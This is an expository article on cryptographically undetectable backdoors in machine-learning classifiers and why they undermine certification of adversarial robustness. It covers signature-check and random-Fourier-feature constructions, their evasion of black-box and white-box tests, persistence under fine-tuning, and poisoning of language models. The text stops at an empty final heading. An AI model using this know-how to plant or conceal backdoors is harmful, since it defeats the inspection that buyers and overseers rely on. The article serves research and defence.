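# What undetectable backdoors imply for certifying adversarial robustness

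## Adversarial examples, robustness claims and untrusted trainers

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret change the model's output by slightly editing its input. Earlier research planted and looked for backdoors largely by trial and error. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor that no efficient test will find. The paper calls this result a significant roadblock to certifying adversarial robustness, which means proving that small changes to an input don't change a model's output. How much the result limits certification depends on what the certifier can inspect and what counts as evidence.

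"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm, called Snoogle, to train a program that decides whether to approve a loan based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank tests the program on applications that Snoogle never saw, and the decisions look as good as promised. But Snoogle has built in a way to get any application approved by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount. It can now sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise reject. The customer changes a few digits, and the bank approves the loan with no reason to suspect anything.

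### Measuring a small edit

The bank's program is a classifier, a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list (here "approve" or "refuse"). An input is a list of numbers, such as the fields of an application or the colour values of an image. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which pass the input through layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine what the arithmetic does.

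A norm is a rule for measuring the size of an edit to an input. The l0 norm counts how many numbers in the input changed (it is not strictly a norm, but the literature treats it as one). The l2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number. An adversarial example for an input is another input, within a stated small distance of it, that the classifier labels differently. The radius of a robustness claim is the size of the largest edit it covers, in a stated norm. A classifier is robust at an input if no adversarial example lies within the radius of that input.

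A toy loan classifier takes income, savings and debt, each on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes 4 × income + 2 × savings − 5 × debt − 1 and approves the loan when the result is above zero. An applicant with income 0.50, savings 0.30 and debt 0.34 scores −0.10 and is refused. Raising income and savings by 0.01 each and lowering debt by 0.01 changes the score to +0.01, an approval. The edit measures 3 in l0, about 0.017 in l2 and 0.01 in l-infinity, so the edited application is an adversarial example at l-infinity radius 0.01. Lowering debt alone by 0.03 also leads to an approval. That edit is smaller in l0 but three times larger in l-infinity, so a robustness claim means little without a stated norm.

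The toy classifier is simple enough that we can also prove a robustness claim. If each input number can change by at most r, the score can rise by at most (4 + 2 + 5) × r, or 11r. At r = 0.009, that is 0.099, slightly less than the 0.10 the applicant needs. The classifier is therefore robust at this input at l-infinity radius 0.009, and no search can find an adversarial example within that radius.

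Adversarial examples exist even in models that nobody has tampered with. According to a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025), two groups independently found an effective way to generate them in 2013, and they have since been found in most kinds of model. Anyone with a good enough search method can exploit these natural examples, but exploiting a planted one can require a secret. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness when the model's trainer may have planted some.

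### Three claims a seller can make

Snoogle could assure a wary bank that the classifier is accurate on average, that attacks on it have failed, or that someone has proved it robust at particular inputs. These assurances are easy to confuse in a sales pitch because all three tend to be reported as percentages.

Accuracy is the one that the bank can readily check for itself. It holds back some applications whose right answers it knows, runs them through the classifier and counts the mistakes. If those applications come from the same population as future customers, the count is a good estimate of the future error rate. What it estimates is an average:

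E[loss(h(X), Y)]

Here h is the classifier, X a random applicant, Y the right answer, and the loss a penalty for getting it wrong. Robustness concerns a different quantity:

E[max loss(h(X + Δ), Y)]

The maximum is taken over every edit Δ within the radius. Held-out data contains many values of X but not the worst X + Δ for each, and collecting more applicants does not help much. Suppose the inputs that trigger a backdoor make up one in a billion of the applications honest customers send. A sample of 10,000 then has about one chance in 100,000 of containing at least one. Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain in *Backdoors in ML*, notes from an MIT course, that accuracy describes average performance, so a model can score well and still fail on the particular inputs someone cares about.

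The accuracy test is even weaker against a competent planter (the party who trains or alters the model and keeps the secret), who designs the backdoored model to pass it. As Goldwasser and colleagues observe, undetectability already implies that accuracy survives, because a backdoored classifier that was noticeably less accurate than an honestly trained one could be detected.

Failed attacks are another kind of evidence for robustness. A tester searches the region around each test input for an adversarial example and finds none. This evidence is only as strong as the search. In the toy case, a random edit within l-infinity radius 0.01 flips the decision about once in 1,900 tries, but an attacker who reads the weights knows which way to push each number and succeeds on the first try. Published defences have a poor record. NIST cites one study that bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial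 examples and another that circumvented 13 defences, both using stronger attacks than the defenders had tried.

A proof covers every edit within the radius, including edits that no attacker has thought of. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) shows how far apart the three claims can be by measuring all of them on the same networks. The test images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and an edit could change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale of 255. One network was trained on adversarial examples. The other had the same architecture but went through certified training, which makes it feasible to prove things about a network.

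| Network | Correct on unedited images | Withstood a standard suite of attacks | Proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised on adversarial examples | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| Certified training | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |

Melis and colleagues recorded about 0% for the first network because the program that looks for proofs had succeeded on none of the first ten images within a limit of 1,000 seconds. This does not mean that the network is fragile. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, explains that attacks over-estimate robustness and proofs under-estimate it, so the true value lies between the two. That gap is about three percentage points for the network with certified training and 72 points for the first network. A guess near the top of the 72-point range is reasonable if an honest laboratory trained the network, but there is no basis for it if Snoogle did.

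### Verifiers and certificates

A verifier is a program that reads a classifier's weights, takes an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the classifier is robust within that radius. Li and colleagues state the task as a minimisation, which is to find the point within the radius where the score of the correct label has the smallest lead over its closest rival. If that lead is above zero, no edit within the radius changes the label. The 11r calculation did this for a classifier with a single row of weights. For the networks in common use, the exact problem is NP-complete, so in practice every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

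A verifier is sound if it never certifies an input at which the classifier is not robust. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, uses the terms in close to their logical sense, in which a sound method proves only true statements and a complete one can prove every true statement. Soundness alone is not enough, since a verifier that rejects every input is sound but useless. Practical incomplete verifiers replace the smallest lead with a lower bound that is quicker to compute. When the bound is below zero, the verifier returns "not verified", and the user does not learn whether an adversarial example exists or the bound was too loose.

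An incomplete verifier is a nuisance for the bank, because it will sometimes fail to certify a robust classifier. An unsound one is far worse, because its certificates may be false. Soundness proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, and Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, showed that they need not hold for a deployed program, which rounds its numbers.

A certificate establishes that a classifier is robust at an input, either by proof or by a bound with a stated error probability. Bounds of the second kind come from methods that rely on random sampling, and a typical one might allow a 0.1% chance of certifying wrongly. Each certificate covers one input, one norm and one radius. To get a figure for a whole model, researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and the verifier certifies at the stated radius.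 The 65.08% in the table is a certified accuracy, so it doesn't guarantee robustness on a new photograph or loan application. To get a guarantee for a new applicant, the bank would have to run the verifier on her application.

### The cryptography behind "undetectable"

Goldwasser and colleagues use "undetectable" in the cryptographic sense, which relies on definitions of an efficient algorithm and a negligible probability. An efficient algorithm may use randomness, but its running time must grow no faster than some polynomial in the security parameter n. Whoever plants the backdoor chooses n, which plays much the same role as the length of a key. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 2⁻ⁿ is negligible but 1/n¹⁰ is not. At n = 128, 2⁻ⁿ is about 3 in 10³⁹.

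Suppose an efficient algorithm receives a random object from one of two sources, such as honest classifiers and backdoored ones, and outputs 1 or 0. The sources are computationally indistinguishable if, for every such algorithm, the probability of outputting 1 differs between them by a negligible amount. The objects may differ greatly, as long as nobody can tell in feasible time. A stronger condition requires the two distributions to nearly coincide, so that even unlimited computing would not help. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) have since met this condition for a large class of deep networks in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*.

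Indistinguishability has to rest on some problem being hard. The most basic such assumption is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but that no efficient algorithm can reverse, except with negligible probability, when given the output for a random input. Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since recovering the primes from the product appears to be very difficult. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and NP are different, which is still an open problem. Cryptography in daily use already depends on the assumption.

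Any one-way function is enough to build a digital signature scheme. The signer generates a private signing key, which can sign any message, and a public verification key, which anyone can use to check whether a signature belongs to a message. The scheme is secure if an efficient forger who holds only the verification key has a negligible chance of producing a new valid pair of message and signature, even after seeing signatures on many messages of the forger's choice. Signatures are suitable for hiding a backdoor because anyone can recognise a valid pair but only the signer can produce new ones.

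To plant a backdoor, the trainer runs a training algorithm that returns a classifier and a backdoor key. A second algorithm takes an input and the key and returns an input within a fixed distance that the classifier labels differently. The backdoor is undetectable relative to an honest training procedure if the backdoored classifiers are computationally indistinguishable from those the honest procedure produces. It is black-box undetectable if this holds for tests that only query the classifier, and white-box undetectable if it holds even for tests that receive all the weights.

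Which of these matters to a bank depends partly on why it outsourced. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* distinguishes two reasons. A bank without expertise leaves every choice to Snoogle and tests the finished product, which puts it in the black-box position. A bank that has the expertise but lacks the computing power can prescribe the architecture and training procedure and inspect the weights, which puts it in the white-box position. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed backdoors for any classifier in the black-box case and for certain simple networks in the white-box case.

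### Who may be untrusted

Like Snoogle, the supplier of the training data could cheat. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs hardly changes as the dataset grows.

The untrusted party could also be a software supplier, in particular whoever provides the compiler that turns a finished model into code for a given machine. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) inserts a backdoor at that stage, after any checks on the data or training are over. The compiler need not be malicious. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes models designed to behave cleanly until an official, unmodified compiler processes them, and to respond to a trigger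 afterwards.

Training and some certification methods use random numbers. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023), in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, tampered with the random numbers used by one certification method and made it misstate robustness by a factor of up to 81. The randomness tests NIST suggests did not detect their example attack.

The trainer is the main case because it delivers the weights and usually handles the data and the random numbers. A dishonest trainer can therefore do most of what a dishonest supplier of either could do. Supervising the trainer is also difficult, because the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues require tampering only with the random numbers. A bank could confirm that its trainer ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and still receive a backdoored classifier.

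## How a digital signature can hide a backdoor in any classifier

Goldwasser and colleagues constructed two kinds of backdoor, and the more general kind does not require tampering with training. An attacker can take any trained classifier, without seeing its training data, and attach a circuit that checks the input for a digital signature. If the circuit finds a valid one, it overrides the classifier. A buyer who tests the model by querying it will almost certainly never submit a valid signature, because that would require forging one.

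### Backdoor, Activate and Train

Let the classifier have two labels, +1 and −1. Formally, a backdoor is a pair of efficient algorithms, Backdoor for planting it and Activate for using it. Backdoor draws labelled examples from the data distribution D, takes the security parameter n, and returns a classifier ĥ and a key bk. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into an edited input x′ that meets two conditions:

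‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ

ĥ(x′) = −ĥ(x)

The planter fixes the norm and the distance γ in advance. Both conditions must hold for every x in a stated set. In the signature construction that set contains all inputs, so the classifier is not robust at radius γ for any input. In a variant of the definition for models that return a score between −1 and +1, Activate also takes a target of −1 or +1, and the score of x′ must be within a stated distance of that target.

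The definition so far doesn't require the backdoor to be secret. Undetectability adds an honest training algorithm, Train, and requires the outputs of Backdoor and Train to be computationally indistinguishable for every data distribution. Besides the black-box and white-box versions, Goldwasser and colleagues define a weaker one for testers who see only averages over the data, such as the expected loss. A bank that checks only accuracy on held-out applications is such a tester.

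The definition sets no standard for the models Train produces. If honest training produces fragile models, an undetectably backdoored model is fragile in the same ways and has one more weakness that only whoever planted the backdoor can use.

The input must also be large enough to hold the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that it contains more than n numbers, or at least more than n bits. A photograph has plenty of space for a 512-bit signature, but a loan form with a few numeric fields has little.

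### A checksum that anyone could copy

The paper's warm-up construction uses a checksum and no cryptography. The planter splits the d input numbers into n groups and picks a string v of n random bits. For each group, the altered network counts the numbers that are zero or more and records 1 if the count is odd and 0 if it is even. If all n results match v, the network outputs the sign of the input number at a position the planter chose beforehand. Otherwise, it returns the original network's output.

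Suppose there are two groups of three numbers, with signs (+, −, +) and (−, −, +). The groups have 2 and 1 plus signs, so their parities are 0 and 1. If v is (1, 1), flipping any one sign in the first group makes the checksum pass. The planter flips at most one sign per group, plus one more to choose the output, so n + 1 changes are enough for any input. If an input is picked without knowledge of v, each group matches with probability 1/2 and the whole checksum passes with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The paper suggests an n such as 2,048, with far more input numbers than that. Flipping a sign moves a number by twice its magnitude, so the edit is small in l0, because few numbers change, but can be large in l-infinity, because a single number can change a lot.

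Someone who only queries the altered network gets the original network's answers until a query happens to pass the checksum. The chance of that in q queries is at most q × 2⁻ⁿ, so the checksum backdoor is already black-box undetectable, provided the network computes the signs exactly.

The checksum backdoor fails if someone reads the weights, because they can see the checksum and copy v from it. It also fails if someone without the weights collects enough backdoored inputs, which all satisfy the same n parity equations, because linear algebra can recover those equations. Snoogle's customers could therefore pool their cleaned profiles, recover the equations and start a rival service.

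### Replacing the checksum with a signature

A digital signature fixes the copying problem because checking a signature and producing one require different keys. The planter generates a signing key sk and a verification key vk, builds vk into the model, and keeps sk as the backdoor key.

The construction treats the input as a string of bits in three parts, (w, y, σ). The last part, σ, is as long as a signature, y is a single bit that encodes a label, and w is everything else. The backdoored model works as follows:

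ĥ(w, y, σ) = the label encoded by y, if σ is a valid signature on (w, y) under vk

ĥ(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ), otherwise

To activate the backdoor, the planter leaves w unchanged, sets y to the desired label, signs the pair (w, y) with sk and writes the signature into σ. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 bits change, and the l2 size of the edit is at most √(n + 1). The signed message includes all of w, so a signature that works for one input does not work for any other.

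Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this backdoor is black-box undetectable for every training procedure, provided that one-way functions exist. The proof is a reduction. Let A be any efficient tester that queries a model and outputs 1 or 0. Run A once with the honest model h and once with ĥ, using the same random choices. The two runs are identical until A submits an input that carries a valid signature. Therefore

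|Pr[A outputs 1 with h] − Pr[A outputs 1 with ĥ]| ≤ Pr[A submits a validly signed input]

If the right-hand side were more than negligible, A could be used to forge signatures. The forger receives vk, trains an honest model h with Train, and runs A with query access to h, using vk to check each query for a valid signature. With more than negligible probability, one of the queries contains a valid signature that the forger never requested. The security of the signature scheme rules this out, so the two probabilities differ by a negligible amount.

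### What a customer learns from a backdoored input

Non-replicability takes more care to define, because a classifier may have natural adversarial examples that anyone can find. Choi and Wu (2026) give a simple definition in *Backdoors in ML Models*, their notes on a lecture by Vinod Vaikuntanathan, one of the construction's four inventors. They call a backdoor non-replicable if it is hard, given only the model, to find a nearby input with a different label. But a fragile classifier fails this condition however good its backdoor is.

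The original definition instead compares an outsider, who has the full model, with a customer, who also has it and can ask the planter to activate any number of inputs. Each tries to produce two inputs within γ of each other that the model labels differently. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient strategy the customer has, the outsider has one whose probability of success differs only negligibly.

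The customer must not simply return an activated input it was given. The formal definition excludes those inputs from only one position in the pair. It has to exclude them from both, because otherwise the customer could return an original input and its activated version in reverse order.

The signature construction qualifies because the outsider could also have found any new pair that a customer finds. Neither input in such a pair can carry a new valid signature, because that would be a forgery, and seeing many genuine signatures does not help a forger. The pair must therefore exploit a weakness of the original classifier h. The outsider could find such a pair by generating new keys, swapping the new verification key into the model, and playing both planter and customer. The resulting pair contains no valid signature, so it also works on the original model. This lets Snoogle sell thousands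 of cleaned profiles without helping its customers clean the next one.

### 513 values in a photograph

A 224 by 224 pixel colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. Changing a value's lowest bit changes the value by 1. The widely used signature scheme Ed25519 produces 512-bit signatures. To store a signature and one bit for the label, the planter needs the lowest bits of 513 values, about 0.3% of the image's values. Choosing among 1,000 labels would take ten label bits, which raises the total to 522.

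On the usual 0-to-1 scale, the edit changes each value by at most 1/255, or about 0.004. Its l2 size is at most √513 / 255, or about 0.09, but is typically closer to 0.06 because around half of the bits are already right by chance.

Quantum computers could in principle break Ed25519. Someone planting a backdoor who was worried about that would need a scheme with longer signatures, such as Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum attacks and has signatures of 2,420 bytes.

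| | Values changed, at most | Largest change to a value | l2 size, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 signature and label bit | 513 | 1/255 | 0.09 |
| Dilithium2 signature and label bit | 19,361 | 1/255 | 0.55 |

Researchers commonly test image classifiers at l-infinity radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and at l2 radii of 0.5 or more. The Ed25519 edit is well within all of these radii. The Dilithium2 edit is within the l-infinity radii, and its l2 size is usually about 0.39. If a classifier contains this backdoor, a seller's claim that it is robust at 2/255 on a given photograph is false.

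Choi and Wu compare planted adversarial examples with those that arise naturally from high-dimensional geometry. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of all strings of a million bits. Michel Talagrand's inequality then implies that 99% of strings are within about 3,000 bit flips of an error. The signature backdoor works on every string with 513 flips, and in theory the number of flips can grow far more slowly than the square root of the input length. Talagrand's bound assumes independent random bits here, so it does not apply directly to photographs. In practice, image networks that nobody has hardened often have natural adversarial examples within 1/255. The backdoor therefore does the most damage when a buyer has reason to believe the classifier is robust.

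*Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) builds a version for image classifiers and tests it on ResNet-18, a standard network. A signature check runs alongside the network and looks for a signed message hidden in the lowest bits of the image. When test images carried valid signatures in the right place, accuracy fell from about 92% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. When the hidden data was even one pixel out of place, accuracy stayed normal. These figures are close to what the design guarantees, since the check replaces the network's answer whenever it finds a valid signature.

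Finding and decoding the hidden data took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18 itself (for Dilithium2 on ImageNet). The model has to check every input for a signature, so a buyer who timed its responses might become suspicious. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, not its response times. The attack also assumes that the planter's image reaches the model unprocessed, because resizing or compressing it would scramble the lowest bits.

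Ngo and colleagues describe their backdoor as non-replicable, but the signed message contains only a text chosen by the attacker and the image's correct label. The check therefore does not appear to stop someone from copying the hidden bits of one backdoored image into another. The original construction prevents this by signing all of w.

### What the weights give away

The signature construction is not white-box undetectable, so its guarantee does not extend to a buyer who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues make no attempt to hide the circuit, and an expert who inspects the network may find a component that checks signatures, which a loan classifier does not need.

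That expert still can't produce an input that triggers the backdoor, because the circuit contains only the verification key, and a signature scheme is secure against forgers who have that key. Goldwasser and colleagues state a separate guarantee, stronger than black-box undetectability, that no efficient procedure can find an input on which ĥ and h differ, even given the full description of ĥ. The expert would know that adversarial examples exist and roughly what they look like, but couldn't produce one. A sound verifier must refuse to certify, which it can do without producing an example.

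Anyone who knows where the signature goes can disable the backdoor. Choi and Wu suggest setting the signature's positions to zero, or filling them with random bits, before each input reaches the model. In the photograph, this would change 513 values by at most 1/255 each, which should have almost no effect on a classifier without a backdoor. But the defender needs to know the positions, and whoever plants the backdoor chooses them. Goldwasser and colleagues also mention a variant that uses error-correcting codes, so the signature still works if some of it is corrupted.

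Planters can make the circuit less conspicuous. Any Boolean circuit can be turned into a neural network of the same depth, so the check can consist of ordinary network units. The paper then makes the circuit shallower with a technique from complexity theory. The planter replaces the signature with a full record of the computation that verifies it, and the network only has to check many small steps in parallel and combine the results. The check then has a fixed depth and adds no layers to a network that is already that deep. The record is longer than the signature, so the figure of 513 values applies only where the model has enough layers, or separate code, to check an Ed25519 signature directly.

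With certain signature schemes based on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), four layers are enough. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such networks to look more like naturally trained ones but could not prove it. They left open whether any backdoor for a natural training procedure can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable.

### Inputs that are not bits

The proof treats every input as a string of zeros and ones, while neural networks accept real numbers. A tester who holds the network can enter 0.3 or −7 where the signature check expects a bit, and the signature scheme's security guarantee does not cover such inputs.

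Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deep Neural Cryptography* how serious the mismatch can be. They converted AES, the standard cipher, in the natural way into a network of ReLUs, common units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They then recovered the secret key in every trial by submitting real-valued inputs.

Adi Shamir's talk *Deep Neural Cryptography*, on this joint work, gives a small example. The unit ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) outputs 1 for the bits 1, 0, 1 and 0 for the other seven combinations. A tester who can enter only bits has to guess the combination, and the number of guesses grows like 2ⁿ for n bits. A tester who can enter real numbers can set every input to 0.5 and then raise one input at a time by n. Here n is 3 and the outputs are 2.5, 0 and 2.5. The positive outputs show which bits are 1, so three queries reveal the combination.

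A signature check contains no secret key to extract. The planter's risk is that the network might accept a real-valued "signature" that corresponds to no valid string of bits. A tester who found one could trigger the backdoor without forging a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues propose encoding each bit as the sign of a number, and the threshold units in their proofs convert any real number into 0 or 1. A ReLU network can't do this for every real number, because its output varies continuously with its input.

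Gerault and colleagues protect the network against real-valued forgeries by adding a few layers. They prove that anyone who can find such a forgery for the protected network can also find an ordinary one. As Shamir describes it, the protected network turns every input below 0.33 into 0 and every input above 0.66 into 1, and forces the output to zero if any input lies between those values.

Their proof assumes exact arithmetic. In *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) found an input value that the protection fails to round on real hardware. They used it to recover the first-round key of the protected AES network in 128 queries, and the attack worked in all four floating-point formats they tried. An additional step blocks the attack, but whether the whole construction can be proved secure in finite precision remains open. Kim and Lee attacked a cipher and did not forge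 a signature, so the backdoor may well be safe. Still, rounding errors can undermine a planter's guarantees, just as they can invalidate a verifier's certificates. The difference between exact and finite-precision arithmetic matters less when the deployed system accepts only whole-number pixel values, because an outside tester then cannot submit a fractional value such as 0.3.

### Fine-tuning and poisoned data

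A bank might try to damage a hidden backdoor by training the delivered model a little further on its own data. This usually means gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Goldwasser and colleagues call a network persistent for a given loss if the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is exactly zero. Gradient descent leaves the weights of such a network unchanged.

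"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any network N can be converted into a persistent network N′ that computes the same function, is about three times the size and is one layer deeper. N′ contains three copies of N and outputs their majority vote. Changing one weight in a copy affects only that copy, and the other two outvote it. A small change to a single weight in the voting unit does not alter the result either. The output therefore has a derivative of zero with respect to every weight, and so does any loss computed from the output.

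This result is strong for gradient descent but limited for fine-tuning. The conversion freezes the entire classifier along with the backdoor, so a bank that tried to fine-tune N′ would see no improvement, which is itself suspicious. Many fine-tuning recipes also penalize large weights. That penalty does not depend on the output, so its gradient isn't zero and the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem also doesn't cover changing many weights at once, for example by adding noise to them, or replacing whole layers.

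An informal argument in the same paper is more worrying for the bank, because it suggests that fine-tuning could improve the loan decisions, as the bank expects, and still leave the backdoor intact. The signature check rejects every input that the bank can produce. If the check's last unit is a ReLU or a threshold, the gradients for the weights inside the check are zero on those inputs, so fine-tuning doesn't change them, while the rest of the network can still learn. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether their white-box backdoors also persist. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) built one of them but did not test its persistence.

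Training is also a poor way to put such a check into a model. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training examples. If those labels are enough to teach the model which inputs are triggers, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can rerun the training procedure and recover the trigger rule. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

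Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a secret-key rule chosen to be hard to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction both stayed at chance. The result assumes that the defender can obtain labelled triggers, which may be difficult if the attacker rarely uses them. Shamir similarly reports that networks trained on examples of the AES cipher memorise them and fail on new inputs. An attacker who wants a signature check therefore has to write it into the model directly. The trainer can do this, and so can anyone else who handles the finished file before the buyer receives it.

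## Backdoors that inspection of the weights cannot reveal

Someone who reads the weights can find a signature check. To hide a backdoor from that reader, an attacker needs a part of the network where random-looking numbers are normal. Some training methods create one by filling a whole layer with random numbers and never adjusting them. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to choose those numbers so that they look random but let someone with a secret key use the backdoor.

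### A layer of random cosines

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the method, called random Fourier features, in 2007. The network has one hidden layer of m units. For each unit, the trainer draws a weight vector g, which holds one standard Gaussian number (mean 0, variance 1) for each of the d input numbers, and a random phase b between 0 and 1. The unit turns an input x into the feature

φ(x) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

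The inner product ⟨g, x⟩ multiplies each weight by the matching input number and adds up the results. The classifier then takes a weighted sum of all m features and returns its sign:

h(x) = sign(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x))

Training chooses only the output weights w. The method became popular because it approximates kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to known examples, with roughly as much computation as fitting a straight line. It is useful to someone planting a backdoor because the hidden layer should look like noise whatever the training data.

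### A key that flips every feature

The planter picks a secret vector bk as the key and draws each g so that ⟨g, bk⟩ falls very close to a half-integer, such as −1.5 or 2.5. We can write it as j + 1/2 + β, where j is a whole number and β a tiny error. Activating the backdoor means adding the key to the input, which does the following to each feature:

cos(2π(⟨g, x + bk⟩ + b))

= cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b + β) + 2πj + π)

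= −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b + β))

≈ −φ(x)

The 2πj has no effect because a cosine repeats every 2π, and the extra π reverses the cosine's sign. Every feature changes sign, so the weighted sum does too, whatever the output weights are.

Suppose the input has two numbers, the key is (1, 1), and two units have weights (0.8, 0.7) and (−0.2, 0.7). Their inner products with the key are 1.5 and 0.5. With phases of 0.1 and 0.6, the input (0.3, 0.5) produces features of −0.37 and 0.77. Adding the key to the input gives (1.3, 1.5), and the features become 0.37 and −0.77. If the output weights are 0.8 and 0.6, the score changes from 0.17 to −0.17.

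In the real construction the flip is slightly inexact, and the errors from many features could add up to more than a score close to zero. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that no valid input has a score too close to zero, and the planter makes β small enough to fit. According to *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, the precision chosen in the original proof is not always enough, but the planter can increase it as needed. The assumption excludes inputs right at the boundary, but ordinary attacks can flip those without a key.

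Theorem 6.3 of Goldwasser and colleagues gives the size of the edit. For any data distribution and any whole number c, the backdoor works within these radii:

l0: γ = d^(1/c)

l2: γ = 2d^(1/(2c))

The backdoor is white-box undetectable under an assumption about lattices. In a photograph with 150,528 values, c = 2 means changing about 388 values, an edit with an l2 size of about 39. At c = 3, the edit changes about 53 values and has an l2 size of about 15.

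These edits alter few numbers, but the two formulas imply a typical change of 2 to each, which would push most altered pixel values off a 0-to-1 scale. By comparison, the signature edit on the same photograph had an l2 norm of at most 0.09. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* notes that the construction assumes inputs are vectors of real numbers that are still meaningful inputs for the model after the shift.

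### Why the weights look Gaussian

If we plot the weight vectors of a network without a backdoor as points, they form a smooth round cloud. In the backdoored network, they gather in thin parallel layers perpendicular to the key, called Gaussian pancakes. When the key has ten non-zero entries, the layers are about 0.16 apart in a cloud with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who knows the key's direction can see the layers, but from almost any other angle the points look like an ordinary Gaussian.

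Telling the two clouds apart is a form of continuous learning with errors, a problem that Joan Bruna, Oded Regev, Min Jae Song and Yi Tang introduced in 2021. The solver receives many pairs (y, z), in which y is a Gaussian vector. Either z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y, or

z = ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where s is a fixed secret vector, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The solver has to say which. Keeping only the vectors y for which z is close to 1/2 yields the pancakes.

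Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient solver for randomly generated pancakes would lead to an efficient quantum algorithm for finding approximately short vectors in any lattice. Cryptographers value this kind of worst-case to average-case proof because it shows that a solver for random instances could be used to crack even the hardest lattices. Theorem 6.3 assumes that no efficient quantum algorithm exists for at least one of two standard lattice problems. Dilithium signatures depend on related problems. Neekon Vafa and colleagues later gave a reduction from ordinary learning with errors that also works under classical assumptions.

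An efficient test for backdoored classifiers would break the lattice assumption, because we could use it to tell whether a batch of vectors of unknown origin were Gaussian or pancakes. We would use the vectors as a hidden layer, train the output weights as usual and run the test on the resulting classifier.

Spectral tests, a common way to look for backdoors, search for a direction in which a set of vectors has unusual variance. They catch many backdoors created by poisoned training data. They fail on the pancakes because the variance along the secret direction is almost exactly 1, as it is in every other direction. The layers are so close together that slicing the cloud hardly changes its overall width. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite lower bounds for closely related problems, which show that any method based on averages over the samples would need superpolynomial work.

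This protection depends entirely on the tester's limited computing power. A moderate number of weight vectors contains enough information to identify the key, so a tester with unlimited computing power could find it by trying every direction.

A sparser edit also makes the key easier to find. The planter confines the pancakes to d^(1/c) randomly chosen input positions and fills the rest with ordinary Gaussian numbers, so the difficulty of finding the key depends on the number of chosen positions, not on the full size of the input. In the photograph with c = 3, the tester faces a lattice problem in about 53 dimensions, which today's computers can solve easily. The theorem holds for every c because it describes what happens as inputs grow without limit. At realistic sizes, the planter would have to alter many more values to keep the key hidden.

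### Tampering only with the random numbers

To plant this backdoor, Snoogle only has to replace the source of the Gaussian weights. It can use any method to train the output weights, including methods that produce certifiably robust linear models, because the key reverses the features before the model applies the output weights.

Snoogle could even show the bank its random numbers, since the proof of undetectability still holds for a tester who sees them. A cryptographic proof that Snoogle ran the agreed program would not expose the backdoor either, unless it also showed where the random numbers came from.

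The main weakness is that a customer who knows both the original application and the cleaned one can copy the key. Activation adds the same vector to every input, so subtracting the original from the cleaned version gives the key, which works on every other application. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* notes a related risk for the planter. If the bank keeps logs and a customer submits both versions, or the same difference recurs between unrelated inputs, the pattern could reveal the backdoor even though inspecting the weights would not.

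### The same approach with ReLUs

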